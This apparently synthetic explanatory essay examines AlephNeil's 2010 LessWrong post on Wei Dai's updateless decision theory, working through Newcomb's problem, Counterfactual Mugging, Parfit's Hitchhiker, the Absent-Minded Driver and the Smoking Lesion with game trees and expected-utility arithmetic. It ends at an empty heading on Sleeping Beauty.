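# AlephNeil's "What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?" (2010)

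## The problems the post addresses and the work it builds on

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* is a short essay that AlephNeil, a pseudonymous newcomer to the web forum LessWrong, posted there on 19 May 2010. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow. The essay is about updateless decision theory (UDT), which another contributor, Wei Dai, proposed. Under UDT, an agent chooses using the probabilities it started with, without adjusting them for what it has since observed.

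Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) presented the idea from the standpoint of an artificial intelligence with access to its own source code. AlephNeil liked the post but thought that a "fairly small 'mathematical signal'" risked being lost under "AI-noise", and tried to extract a simple lesson that people could use on its own. When a reader suggested sending the analysis to a journal, AlephNeil replied that the theory was Wei Dai's and Vladimir Nesov's. AlephNeil also said in the comments that about a quarter of the motive for writing was to see whether anybody would correct the account.

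AlephNeil drew the problems as diagrams without payoffs, assuming that everyone on the forum already knew them, though most people outside the forum do not.

### Probability and utility

A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Utility is a number representing how much someone wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

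Wei Dai used the example of an urn with five red balls and five white, drawn one at a time without replacement. The prior probability that the second ball is red is 1/2. Suppose the first ball is red. The probability of that result, called the likelihood, is 4/9 if the second ball is red and 5/9 if it is white. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior of 1/2 gives 4/18 and 5/18, and scaling these to sum to 1 gives posteriors of 4/9 for red and 5/9 for white.

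Suppose a ticket costs $4.80 and pays $10 if the second ball is red, and let utility equal dollars. Buying the ticket is worth 5.00 − 4.80 = 0.20 under the prior but about 4.44 − 4.80 = −0.36 under the posterior, so someone who has seen the red ball should turn it down.

In what AlephNeil calls naive decision theory (NDT), an agent updates on the evidence and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Wei Dai used the urn example to show that updateless decision theory reproduces the effect of updating in ordinary cases like this one, but the two theories disagree in other cases.

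### Six problems

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, features a predictor that LessWrong's contributors call Omega. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the closed one. Omega has already put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a version in which the predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

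In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city in return for money on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but is very good at spotting lies, so rescues only someone who will pay. AlephNeil suggested utilities of 0 for staying in the desert, 10 for a free rescue and 9 for a rescue followed by payment.

Counterfactual Mugging begins with Omega tossing a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100; on tails, Omega hands over $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has come up heads, and Omega, who never lies, explains all this and asks for the money. (Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, had the demand come on tails. Wei Dai and AlephNeil turned the coin round.)

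The Absent-Minded Driver comes from a 1997 paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver's route has two intersections that look alike, and on reaching one, the driver cannot remember whether it is the first or the second. The driver scores 0 for leaving the road at the first, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

Sleeping Beauty is also a puzzle about memory. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The usual question is how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. That question involves no payoffs, but AlephNeil drew the puzzle as a decision problem anyway, "for no particularly good reason".

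The Smoking Lesion is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares trace the problem to the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1980. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 percent of them a fatal lung cancer, which only 1 percent of people without the lesion get. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. She values smoking at 1,000 and avoiding the cancer at 1,000,000.

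### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have two standard accounts of how to evaluate an action, and Newcomb's problem separates them.

An evidential decision theorist judges each action by how good it would be to learn that she had taken it, so she takes only the closed box. If she learned that she had taken only that box, it would be 99 percent likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both, she would have a 1 percent chance of the million plus the sure $1,000, for an expected $11,000.

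A causal decision theorist judges an action by what it would cause. Omega filled the closed box or left it empty before she arrived, and she can't change that now. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 1,000,000q and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she takes both whatever q is.

Both of them are computing the same kind of sum:

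EU(a) = Σ P(o if a; x) · U(o)

Here a is an action, x is everything the agent has observed so far, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about what "if" means. An evidential theorist treats the action as one more fact to condition on. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the causal theorist's calculation as taking a diagram of causes, cutting every link that runs into the action, setting the action by hand, and letting only its effects change.

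Omega can foresee that causal theorists will take both boxes, so they usually get only $1,000. Some of them, including James Joyce, answer that the problem just rewards irrationality. A problem could be built to do that. For example, a predictor could reward only people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares object that Omega's payout depends only on the choice it foresees, not on the reasoning behind it, so anyone can get the larger prize by predictably taking one box. That seems to answer the alphabet comparison, but it won't persuade someone who thinks giving up $1,000 is foolish whatever the reasoning.

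In the Smoking Lesion problem, the evidential theorist looks foolish. She gives up a pleasure that does her no harm because smoking would be evidence that her arteries are unhealthy, while the causal theorist smokes. Some refinements of evidential theory have the evidential theorist smoke, but they also have her take both boxes from Omega. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that no rational agent could consistently take one box and smoke. Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which an agent does both.

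AlephNeil objects to NDT's updating, and at first stays out of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists. NDT takes the likelihoods as given, so where the two camps disagree, someone has to choose between them "dogmatically" before the problem is well defined.

### Why Counterfactual Mugging troubles both

Counterfactual Mugging is difficult for both causal and evidential decision theory because both take account of what the agent has observed, the x in the formula, before comparing actions. After heads, the agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing. Paying can't cause her to receive the $10,000, and it isn't evidence that she will, because she already knows that the coin fell the other way. The evidential theorist could benefit in Newcomb's problem from not knowing what was in the box, but here she has no such uncertainty. She therefore refuses to pay, as does the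 causal theorist, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*.

Before the toss the same agent would have wanted the opposite. Nesov works out the value of being someone who pays:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

An agent who would refuse to pay gains nothing from the game. If she had advance warning, she could sign a contract that costs her $1,000 if she fails to hand over the $100, and then paying would be easy. In Nesov's version she can't do this, because she first hears of the game after the coin has landed. The game is also never repeated. Nesov asks readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, so the agent can't take comfort in another version of herself collecting the prize.

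Parfit's Hitchhiker has the same structure with higher stakes. Once the agent is safe in the city, neither theory gives her a reason to pay the driver. The driver predicts that she won't pay and leaves her in the desert.

One reader of Nesov's post replied with a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the chance of meeting Omega. A disposition to pay is then worth $4,950(1 − p) and a disposition to refuse is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only while p is below about 0.33. Replying that the agent has in fact met Omega is awkward, because that is an observation, and the case for paying already disregards the observation of how the coin landed. A better reply is that the two predictors need not be equally probable to begin with. Either way, the case for paying depends on a prior over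 which predictors exist, and Nesov's statement of the problem implicitly supplies one.

Planning and acting can favor different choices even in problems without a predictor. Milano and Perea, in later work on the Absent-Minded Driver, note that in most of the literature the best plan made in advance is no longer best once the driver sees an exit and updates. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied any inconsistency but granted that the considerations at the two stages differ. AlephNeil sees this gap between planning and acting in most of these problems, and finds it odd because what a person ought to do at a given moment should not depend on whether she thinks about it from afar or on the spot.

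### From March 2009 to May 2010

Some of these ideas predate LessWrong. Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher David Gauthier with advocating in 1994 that people choose whole policies instead of single actions. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai emailed a mailing list in 2006 with what Wei Dai later called a "proto-UDT". The timeline also lists a 2007 blog post by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about a procedure of Joshua Von Korff's that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

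On the forum, the sequence began on 19 March 2009, when Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*. That July, a contributor wrote in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* that it had stirred up "the biggest hornet's nest I've ever seen" there.

On 20 July, Yudkowsky (2009) wrote in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* that he had his own theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), but had not written it up. TDT dealt with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker, but he had no general theory that would make an agent pay in Counterfactual Mugging. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but had no good way to formalize this. Readers pressed him to publish TDT.

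Wei Dai saw little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, and on 13 August he posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which combined ideas from the forum with a few additions. His theory had no name until six days later, when Yudkowsky (2009) wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems "with their updateless decision theory". In the same post he finally summarised TDT, under which an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it carries out, including wherever else that computation is run or simulated. Yudkowsky published a full-length account, *Timeless Decision Theory*, in 2010.

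On 16 September 2009, Wei Dai brought the economists' problem to the forum in *The Absent-Minded Driver* and asked why professional decision theorists had missed the solution that LessWrong had more or less converged on. The August version of the theory, UDT1, has an agent look for the best output for the particular input it has received. In February 2010 a correction replaced it with UDT1.1, in which the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. AlephNeil's post, three months later, links to the August version.

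## The game trees and the rule for choosing

AlephNeil models a decision as a tree that starts at a single point and forks wherever events could go more than one way. Each complete path, called a branch, ends in a utility. The player chooses which way to go at a Player node, while the outcome at a Nature node is random, with probabilities fixed at the outset. The images have since disappeared from *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, as later commenters complained, so the trees described here are reconstructed from its text, and most of the payoffs have been added.

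Coloured boxes group the Player nodes. All the nodes inside a blue box look the same to the player, so she must follow the same strategy at each of them, either a definite action or a fixed probability for each action. AlephNeil calls such a group an "information state" and uses "player-instance" for each occasion on which the player chooses.

### What updating does to a tree

The example of the urn and the $4.80 ticket on a red second ball can be drawn as a simple tree. In this tree, Nature draws both balls but shows the player only the first. The four possible draws are red-red and white-white, with probability 2/9 each, and red-white and white-red, with probability 5/18 each. The two draws that begin with red lead to Player nodes in a blue box, and the two that begin with white lead to Player nodes in an orange box.

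Under NDT, a player who sees a red ball greys out every branch that does not pass through the blue box. The remaining probabilities, 2/9 and 5/18, no longer sum to 1, so she scales them up to the posteriors of 4/9 and 5/9. As before, she turns down the ticket.

She could also leave the whole tree in colour and compare complete strategies:

| Strategy | Average over the whole tree |
|---|---|
| Never buy | $0.00 |
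| Always buy | $0.20 |
| Buy only after red | −$0.18 |
| Buy only after white | $0.38 |

The best strategy is to buy only after white, so she again turns the ticket down when she sees red. The two methods agree because what she does in the blue box affects only the blue branches. Greying out the other branches removes a quantity she couldn't have changed, and scaling up what remains doesn't change which action is best. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Wei Dai had noted in November 2009 that an agent could skip the scaling and still act the same way.

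### Several moves and a good memory

Taken literally, NDT covers one player with one opportunity to act. A reader objected that standard decision theory handles repeated choices and other people well. AlephNeil agreed that these were no problem for standard theory, and said that NDT was only a narrow procedure for comparison. NDT can't handle a second person if the player knows only what that person wants, because the player would first need a decision theory to work out what the person will do. AlephNeil therefore keeps to a single player and treats everyone else as a machine whose behaviour the player predicts from how it works.

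NDT still works for a single player with several moves, provided that she forgets nothing and the tree contains only Player and Nature nodes. She starts with the last decision and works backwards. Suppose the ticket seller offers to show her the first ball for 10 cents before she decides whether to buy. If she looks, she will decline after a red ball, which is worth $0, and buy after a white one, which is worth about $0.76. Red and white are equally likely, so looking is worth about $0.38 less the 10 cents, or $0.28. Buying without looking is worth $0.20, so she should pay to look.

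This works because she remembers what she has already done. Her earlier choices multiply the probability of every branch still open to her by the same factor, which cancels when she rescales the probabilities. The game must also end after a finite number of moves so that there is a last decision to start from. AlephNeil adds that if the utility is a sum of amounts earned at each move, the player can solve each information state as a separate problem.

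### Forgetful players and Omega nodes

Game theorists would recognise most of this. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define the same trees, with chance nodes for Nature and "information sets" for the boxes. They say a player has perfect recall if her information sets reflect everything she has done so far. A player without perfect recall may only have forgotten some earlier information, or she may pass through the same information set twice on one branch, which they call absentmindedness.

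AlephNeil's two examples of forgetfulness both involve absentmindedness, meaning that a player can pass through the same box more than once in a single game. In the Absent-Minded Driver, the blue box contains both intersections, and a driver who goes straight on at the first enters it again at the second. In Sleeping Beauty, the tails branch passes through the box on Monday and again on Tuesday. Beauty can't affect how often she wakes, but the driver's choice determines whether there is a second player-instance. To use NDT, the driver would need the probability that she is at the second intersection, but that depends on how likely she is to go straight on at the first, which is what she is trying to decide.

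The other extension is a third kind of node, the Omega node, where the branch taken depends on the player's strategy for some information state, whether or not she has carried it out yet. AlephNeil describes the predictors at these nodes as "telepathic robots", which can read the player's mind but have no goals. An Omega node's probabilities, unlike a Nature node's, change when the player's strategy changes. The trees that Tewolde and colleagues define have no equivalent.

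Counterfactual Mugging uses all three kinds of node. Nature tosses a coin. Heads leads to a Player node in a blue box, where the player pays $100 or refuses. Tails leads to an Omega node, where the predictor pays her $10,000 or nothing, depending on her strategy for the blue box. A player who updates on heads greys out the tails branch, even though her strategy determines what happens there. Greying out was harmless with the urn because she had no influence over the branches she removed.

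The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records a more formal version of this point. In the same November 2009 post, Wei Dai discussed a set of axioms by the economist Paolo Ghirardato. An agent behaves as if it updated and then maximized expected utility exactly when it satisfies these axioms. Wei Dai pointed out that one of them fails in problems like Counterfactual Mugging and the Absent-Minded Driver.

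### The rule

AlephNeil's rule is to stop conditioning on the blue box and choose the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility. Once the player fixes a strategy, every branch has a definite probability, so she can take an average over the whole tree:

EU(s) = Σ P(b; s) · U(b)

Here s is a strategy, b is a branch, U(b) is the utility at its end, and the sum runs over all branches. P(b; s) is the product of the probabilities of the steps along the branch. At a Nature node, the probability is fixed. At a Player node, it is the probability that s assigns to that action in that information state. At an Omega node, it is the probability that the predictor takes that step, given s. The agent uses this formula to compare strategies rather than actions, and unlike the ordinary formula for expected utility, it does not include an observation x.

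For trees without Omega nodes, this is the formula that Tewolde and colleagues give for a strategy's "ex-ante" utility, meaning its value before the game begins. Planning a whole strategy in advance was therefore not a new idea. The rule can be hard to apply. A player with perfect recall can find the best strategy efficiently, but Tewolde and colleagues show that for forgetful players even deciding whether some strategy reaches a given target is NP-hard, so no efficient general method probably exists. cousin_it's *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014) later modelled UDT on the same textbook definitions. The Absent-Minded Driver was the simplest case, since economists already treated it as a game of this form.

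### Parfit's Hitchhiker

In the comments, a reader who understood expectation, utility and conditioning separately asked what "unconditional expected utility" meant. AlephNeil answered with Parfit's Hitchhiker. The tree begins with an Omega node, which represents the driver. If the driver leaves the agent in the desert, the branch ends with a payoff of 0. If the driver takes her to the city, she reaches the only Player node, where paying gives 9 and not paying gives 10.

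At that node she knows exactly where she is in the tree, so she ignores the desert outcome, compares 10 with 9, and keeps her money. Judged from the start of the game, a strategy of paying is worth 9, because the driver rescues an agent who has it, while a strategy of not paying is worth 0, because the driver abandons her. AlephNeil advises the agent to "deliberately 'forget'" where she is and look for the strategy that would do best over many complete runs of the game.

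The reader was still puzzled because the example doesn't show any probabilities. They are all 0 or 1, since the driver never makes a mistake. If the driver instead judges correctly with probability a, paying is worth 9a and not paying is worth 10(1 − a). Paying is better when a is above 10/19, or about 53 percent, so the driver needs to be only slightly more accurate than chance.

### Newcomb's problem

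The same reader suggested that Newcomb's problem would be easier to follow if Omega were right 90 percent of the time. The tree starts with an Omega node, where Omega either fills the closed box or leaves it empty. Each possibility leads to a Player node, and one blue box surrounds both Player nodes because the player can't see what Omega did.

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

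Taking one box wins easily, and updating makes no difference to this result. Every branch in this tree passes through the blue box, so conditioning on it greys out nothing, and the posterior is the same as the prior. An evidential decision theorist, who does update, also takes one box.

The result depends on the Omega node. If it were replaced with a Nature node that fills the closed box with a fixed probability, taking both boxes would have an expected payoff $1,000 higher, even under the prior probabilities. A causal decision theorist would draw the tree this way, so she could follow AlephNeil's rule exactly and still take both boxes.

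AlephNeil partly acknowledged this in a technical note in the comments. Taking one box is best if the player conditions on nothing, but taking both is best if she conditions on "the sigma-algebra generated by" the event that Omega predicts one box. This means she considers separately the case where Omega predicted one box and the case where it did not. In the first she compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, and in the second $0 with $1,000, so taking both boxes gets her more in each case. She hasn't seen the prediction, so she is holding it fixed rather than updating on evidence, a difference that the name "updateless" tends to obscure.

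Refusing to update does matter if the closed box is made of glass. The philosopher Schwarz discusses such a version in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose the predictor is again right 90 percent of the time. Judged from the outset, always taking only the right-hand box, which may hold the million, is still worth $900,000, and always taking both is worth $101,000. But a player who sees the million and updates compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes.

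Working each problem in three ways separates the two ingredients:

| Problem | Omega node, with updating | Omega node, no updating | Nature node, no updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, closed box | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb, glass boxes | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker | Don't pay | Pay | Don't pay |
| Counterfactual Mugging | Don't pay | Pay | Don't pay |

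All four of AlephNeil's answers depend on the Omega node, and three also require that the player not update. Someone who rejects the Omega node won't be persuaded by the arithmetic. Schwarz, for example, grants that people who take one box usually leave richer, but still defends the causal theorist's choice. He says that which agent does better depends on whether we compare agents facing the same choice or ask which kind of agent an engineer should build. AlephNeil's formula averages over the whole tree, which is the engineer's comparison, so it can't show that that comparison is the right one.

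AlephNeil's player receives a game tree with the node types already marked, whereas the agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* has to use its "mathematical intuition" to judge whether Omega's prediction depends on its output.

### The Smoking Lesion

In the Smoking Lesion, the rule's recommendation depends on that marking. AlephNeil admits that the tree looks the same as the one for Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in Omega's place and a probabilistic link to the player's action. Suppose a player whose strategy is to smoke has a 90 percent chance of having the lesion, and one whose strategy is to abstain has a 10 percent chance. With the cancer rates given earlier, smokers get cancer 89.2 percent of the time and abstainers 10.8 percent. Smoking is then worth 1,000 − 892,000 = −891,000 and abstaining is worth −108,000, so the rule recommends abstaining. If the lesion is a Nature node,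 the risk of cancer is the same whether or not the player smokes, and smoking is better by 1,000.

AlephNeil chooses the Nature node, reasoning from Wei Dai's picture of the player as a subroutine called S. Other programs may inspect or simulate S, but the decision-maker controls what S contains. Omega only reads the code. The lesion is supposed to make people smoke without changing what they want, and AlephNeil takes this to mean that it has written part of the code before the player gets to it. An updateless agent wants to "wipe the slate clean" and write the whole procedure from scratch. This removes the link between lesion and choice, so the agent smokes.

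One commenter called the account of UDT "spot on" but said that reframing the Smoking Lesion to get the correct answer "seems like cheating". The complaint is fair, because AlephNeil deletes the link between lesion and smoking, which is part of the problem. If the person drawing the tree can pick whichever node type gives the answer she already favours, the rule plays no part in reaching that answer.

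AlephNeil can reply that the two nodes differ in a way that doesn't depend on which answer anyone prefers. A different strategy would have changed Omega's prediction but not whether the player had the lesion. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in his 2010 paper, answering Nozick's challenge to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like this one. An agent who can commit in advance gains by committing to take one box, but not by committing to avoid a habit that is merely correlated with a bad gene, because the commitment doesn't affect whether she has the gene.

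How the lesion works also matters. In the version described earlier, it makes people love smoking. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a LessWrong post by Caspar Oesterheld, considers whether the real evidence might then be the urge, or "tickle", that the agent feels. If so, once she has noticed the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence about her arteries, so even an evidential theorist can smoke. AlephNeil rules this out by assuming that the lesion doesn't affect what the player wants, and so has to find another way to break the link.

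AlephNeil may not need to break the correlation between smoking and the lesion. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that it makes them smoke 80 percent of the time whatever they decide. Among people who decide to abstain, smoking is then strongly linked to the lesion, since only those with the lesion smoke. The chance of cancer is 50 percent under either strategy. Deciding to smoke has an expected utility of −499,000. Deciding to abstain has an expected utility of −499,600, because the player still smokes 40 percent of the time. Deciding to smoke is therefore better by 600, even with the correlation still in the tree. This seems a better answer to the charge of cheating than AlephNeil's own, but it still assumes that the player's strategy is unrelated to whether she has the lesion, which an evidential theorist won't accept.

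Johannes Treutlein (2017), in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, quoted the passage about the clean slate and objected that it "seems wrong". If an agent rewrites its own code, the rewriting also has a physical cause, which can be correlated with other things in the world. Treutlein's test case is the Coin Flip Creation problem, in which Omega created the agent after tossing a coin. On heads, Omega made an agent that would take one box in this problem, and put the million in the box. On tails, it made an agent that would take both, and left the box empty. An agent that ignores the link to the coin takes both boxes, and so is in the world without the million. Treutlein concluded that evidential decision theory is right to recommend one box, but admitted being unsure how UDT works.

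The example counts against wiping the slate clean, because a tree with a Nature node for the coin and a free choice after it contains branches that can't occur, such as an agent created on heads taking both boxes. But it is a weaker argument for taking one box. One commenter imagined three teachers, each with a different decision theory and each raising one child created on heads and one created on tails. In every pair, the heads child gets the million, whatever the teacher taught. Treutlein replied that Omega could have arranged for each child to find the suitable theory convincing. Another commenter thought that a selfish UDT agent would take one box after all, since it could prove from the set-up that taking one box goes with finding the money. If so, the clean slate is AlephNeil's interpretation and UDT doesn't require it.

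The tree in which the lesion can override a decision also covers this problem. Here the coin completely overrides the agent's strategy, so every strategy is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500 and the rule doesn't favor any of them. In a second version, Omega creates the agent in the same way but simulates its decision before filling the box. Treutlein expected UDT to take both boxes in the original and probably one box in this version, and found that odd because the correlation is the same in both. Including the override in the tree removes the oddity, because the simulation only reproduces an action that the coin had already determined, and every strategy is again worth $500,500.

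## Treating a predictor or a second occasion as the same player

Averaging over the whole tree shows which strategy does best from the outset, but an agent already partway along a branch can still ask why that should matter to her. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil answers with four theses. The first is that there is no objective present moment, and the second is that nobody has a subjective identity that persists through time. The third is that a person does not differ in principle from an automaton that functions identically. The fourth is that every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe, so seeing a single result is an illusion of perspective.

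AlephNeil writes that anyone who takes this seriously is "forced to conclude" that an Omega node linked to a Player node is equivalent to a second Player node in the same information state. The problem can then be described without a predictor: the player acts twice and cannot tell the two occasions apart.

### Counterfactual Mugging as a button

Redrawn this way, Counterfactual Mugging becomes a game with a button. Someone tosses a coin, and the player decides whether to press the button without seeing the result. Pressing loses $100 on heads and gains $10,000 on tails, an average gain of $4,950, so almost anyone would press. AlephNeil calls this version "much less of a headache to think about".

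The modified game is no longer puzzling because the player doesn't know how the coin landed. In the original story she does know, so paying looks like a pure loss. For the two games to match, the player on the tails branch must also hear that the coin came up heads. In a sense she does, because Omega has to work out what she would do on hearing "heads" in order to predict her. If that calculation counts as her, then she can't infer from hearing "heads" how the coin landed.

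The statistician Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, made a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. To be accurate enough, the predictor would almost certainly have to simulate the participant's brain. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation is conscious too, and the participant can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the million to go into the box, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to take only that box. Neal adds that this requires the simulated person to have some sympathy for the real one, or to have intended the money for charity all along.

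AlephNeil's four theses include no such condition, but it is implicit in the trees, because each branch ends in one utility that every player-instance on it shares. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) gives an example of how this can fail. Two nationalists may both believe "my country right or wrong" and still want different things, because "my" refers to a different country for each. Similarly, a simulated agent who wanted money only for her simulated self would have no reason to win $10,000 for somebody else.

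An agent who considers whether she is a simulation can also reach a different answer from AlephNeil's rule. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on heads and offers $100 on tails, where it makes its prediction by running two simulations. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be the real person or either simulation, she assigns a 2/3 chance to winning $100 and a 1/3 chance to losing $101, so she pays. But over many tosses, she loses an average of 50 cents per toss by paying. The rule avoids this mistake because it counts branches, and the two simulations on the tails branch earn only one prize.

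### What the replacement needs

The argument depends mostly on the third thesis, which allows Omega's calculation to stand in for the player. The second thesis supports the third, because if a person were something more than the way she functions, the calculation might only imitate her. The first thesis denies that the moment when she chooses has any special status, which matters when Omega made its prediction the day before.

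Only Counterfactual Mugging seems to need the fourth thesis, because there the prize lies on a branch that the player knows she is not on. Even there, the thesis helps less than it appears to. Nesov had already asked readers to set aside parallel worlds in which the coin landed the other way. One could also replace the coin with a fact of arithmetic, such as whether the 1,341,735th digit of pi is even, which is Neal's example of uncertainty without physical chance. That digit is the same in every universe, so an agent who pays only because a counterpart elsewhere really collects the prize should now refuse, but the rule still requires her to pay if her prior was 1/2.

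The four theses are also not enough to reach AlephNeil's conclusion, because someone could believe them all and care only about her own branch. She must care about the other branches too, in proportion to their prior probabilities. *another attempt to explain udt*, which appeared on LessWrong that November, makes this explicit by telling the reader "You're all your copies at once" and stipulating that the heads-universe and the tails-universe have equal weight.

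The arithmetic of the replacement needs no metaphysics. Suppose the player pays with probability q and Omega awards the prize with probability q. Then both the original game and the button game are worth

0.5 × (−100q) + 0.5 × 10,000q = 4,950q

Every strategy therefore scores the same in both, and a person who thinks Omega's calculation is merely a calculation can still accept the rule as a plan made in advance. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defends this way of planning for AI systems and teams. An agent may control only the current move, but it should judge that move by its effect on the value of the whole game, as calculated before the game starts. Team members can do this without believing they are all one person. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, keeps the usual recommendations but explains them as something like "cooperating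 with your past self".

In Counterfactual Mugging the past self never made a plan, so the agent needs a reason to follow a plan that she only would have made. Armstrong's reason is that outsiders can exploit people whose preferences change predictably. Before the toss, an agent who knew about the game would pay a fee to bind herself to handing over the $100, and after heads she would pay another to be free of the obligation. That is a good reason to be consistent when somebody is around to collect the fees, but in Nesov's story nobody is. AlephNeil's theses would supply the missing reason, since without a privileged present it wouldn't matter when she made the plan, but they are far more controversial than the advice to plan ahead.

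### The Absent-Minded Driver

AlephNeil also runs the replacement in the other direction, turning a second occasion into a predictor. Keep the driver's first intersection as a Player node, and at the second put a robot that reads her strategy and goes straight on with the same probability, p. The driver now makes one choice, and she knows where she makes it. With probability 1 − p she leaves at the first exit and scores 0. Otherwise she reaches the robot, which leaves the road for a score of 4 or continues for a score of 1:

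EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope is 4 − 6p, so the best p is 2/3, with a value of 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and always leaving is worth 0.

The paradox appears when the driver reaches an intersection and asks which one it is. Suppose she has been using p = 2/3. She then reaches the second intersection on two trips out of three, so three of every five intersections she reaches are first ones, and she gives the first a probability of 3/5. The rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p² from the first intersection and 4 − 3p from the second. Piccione and Rubinstein weighted these values by 3/5 and 2/5, and the weighted sum is highest at p = 1/3.

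Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, points out that the 3/5 should itself change with p. The first intersection has probability 1/(1 + p), and the weighted average becomes

[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)] / (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

This peaks at about p = 0.53. Neither calculation predicts what the driver will actually score:

| Calculation | Best p | Score she expects | Average score she gets |
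|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of the trip | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| At an intersection, with the 3/5 fixed | 0.33 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| At an intersection, with the probability depending on p | 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |

The last formula is twice 4p − 3p², divided by 1 + p. The doubling comes from counting a trip once at each intersection it passes through, and doesn't affect which p is best. Dividing by 1 + p, the average number of intersections per trip, shifts the best p downward because it favors strategies that reach fewer intersections. A driver who reasons this way would pay to swap her 2/3 coin for a 0.53 coin, and would do worse as a result.

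Aumann, Hart and Perry had the driver treat her behaviour at the other intersection as fixed while choosing at this one. If she continues with probability 2/3 there, nothing she does here can improve her expected score, so 2/3 is stable. Schwarz found this unsatisfying because every other choice then looks equally good to her. He thinks the mistake lies in the probabilities. If she gives the first intersection 1 − p/2 instead, adjusts her other beliefs to match, and assumes that she chooses alike at both, her calculation during the trip again gives 4p − 3p². AlephNeil's rule gives the same formula without first settling how probable each intersection is.

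### The driver and the hitchhiker

If the robot and the driver change places, so that the robot comes first, the tree has the shape of Parfit's Hitchhiker. AlephNeil found this match "even more interesting". The hitchhiker pays with probability p, and the person who might rescue her samples that strategy once and drives her to the city only if the sample comes out as "pay". With the same utilities as before, her strategy is worth

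p × [9p + 10(1 − p)] = 10p − p²

The hitchhiker's value is p × [9p + 10(1 − p)], which is the driver's expression, p × [1p + 4(1 − p)], with 9 and 10 in place of 1 and 4. But the hitchhiker's value simplifies to 10p − p², which increases all the way to p = 1, so the hitchhiker should always pay, for a value of 9.

The difference comes from the size of the loss. Paying costs the hitchhiker a tenth of what the rescue is worth, while the driver loses three quarters of her score by missing the second exit. If the ride cost 6 instead of 1, the hitchhiker's value would be 10p − 6p², and she would do best by paying five times in six. That would earn her about 4.17, against 4 for always paying. This works only because the predictor samples her strategy. A predictor who refused anyone with any chance of not paying would leave her in the desert.

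The match gives people who accept the planning answer for the driver a reason to accept it for the hitchhiker too. They can resist by pointing out that the driver can't tell her two intersections apart, whereas the hitchhiker can see that she is in the city. Treating the cases alike means supposing that the sampled hitchhiker also seems to herself to be in the city, just as the button game supposed that Omega's calculation "hears" heads. The mathematics differs in a related way. *Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that in games without Omega nodes, what a player would do in an information state she never reaches has no effect on her expected utility. In the hitchhiker's game it does have an effect, because she never reaches the city if she would never pay there.

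### Does Sleeping Beauty's question have an answer?

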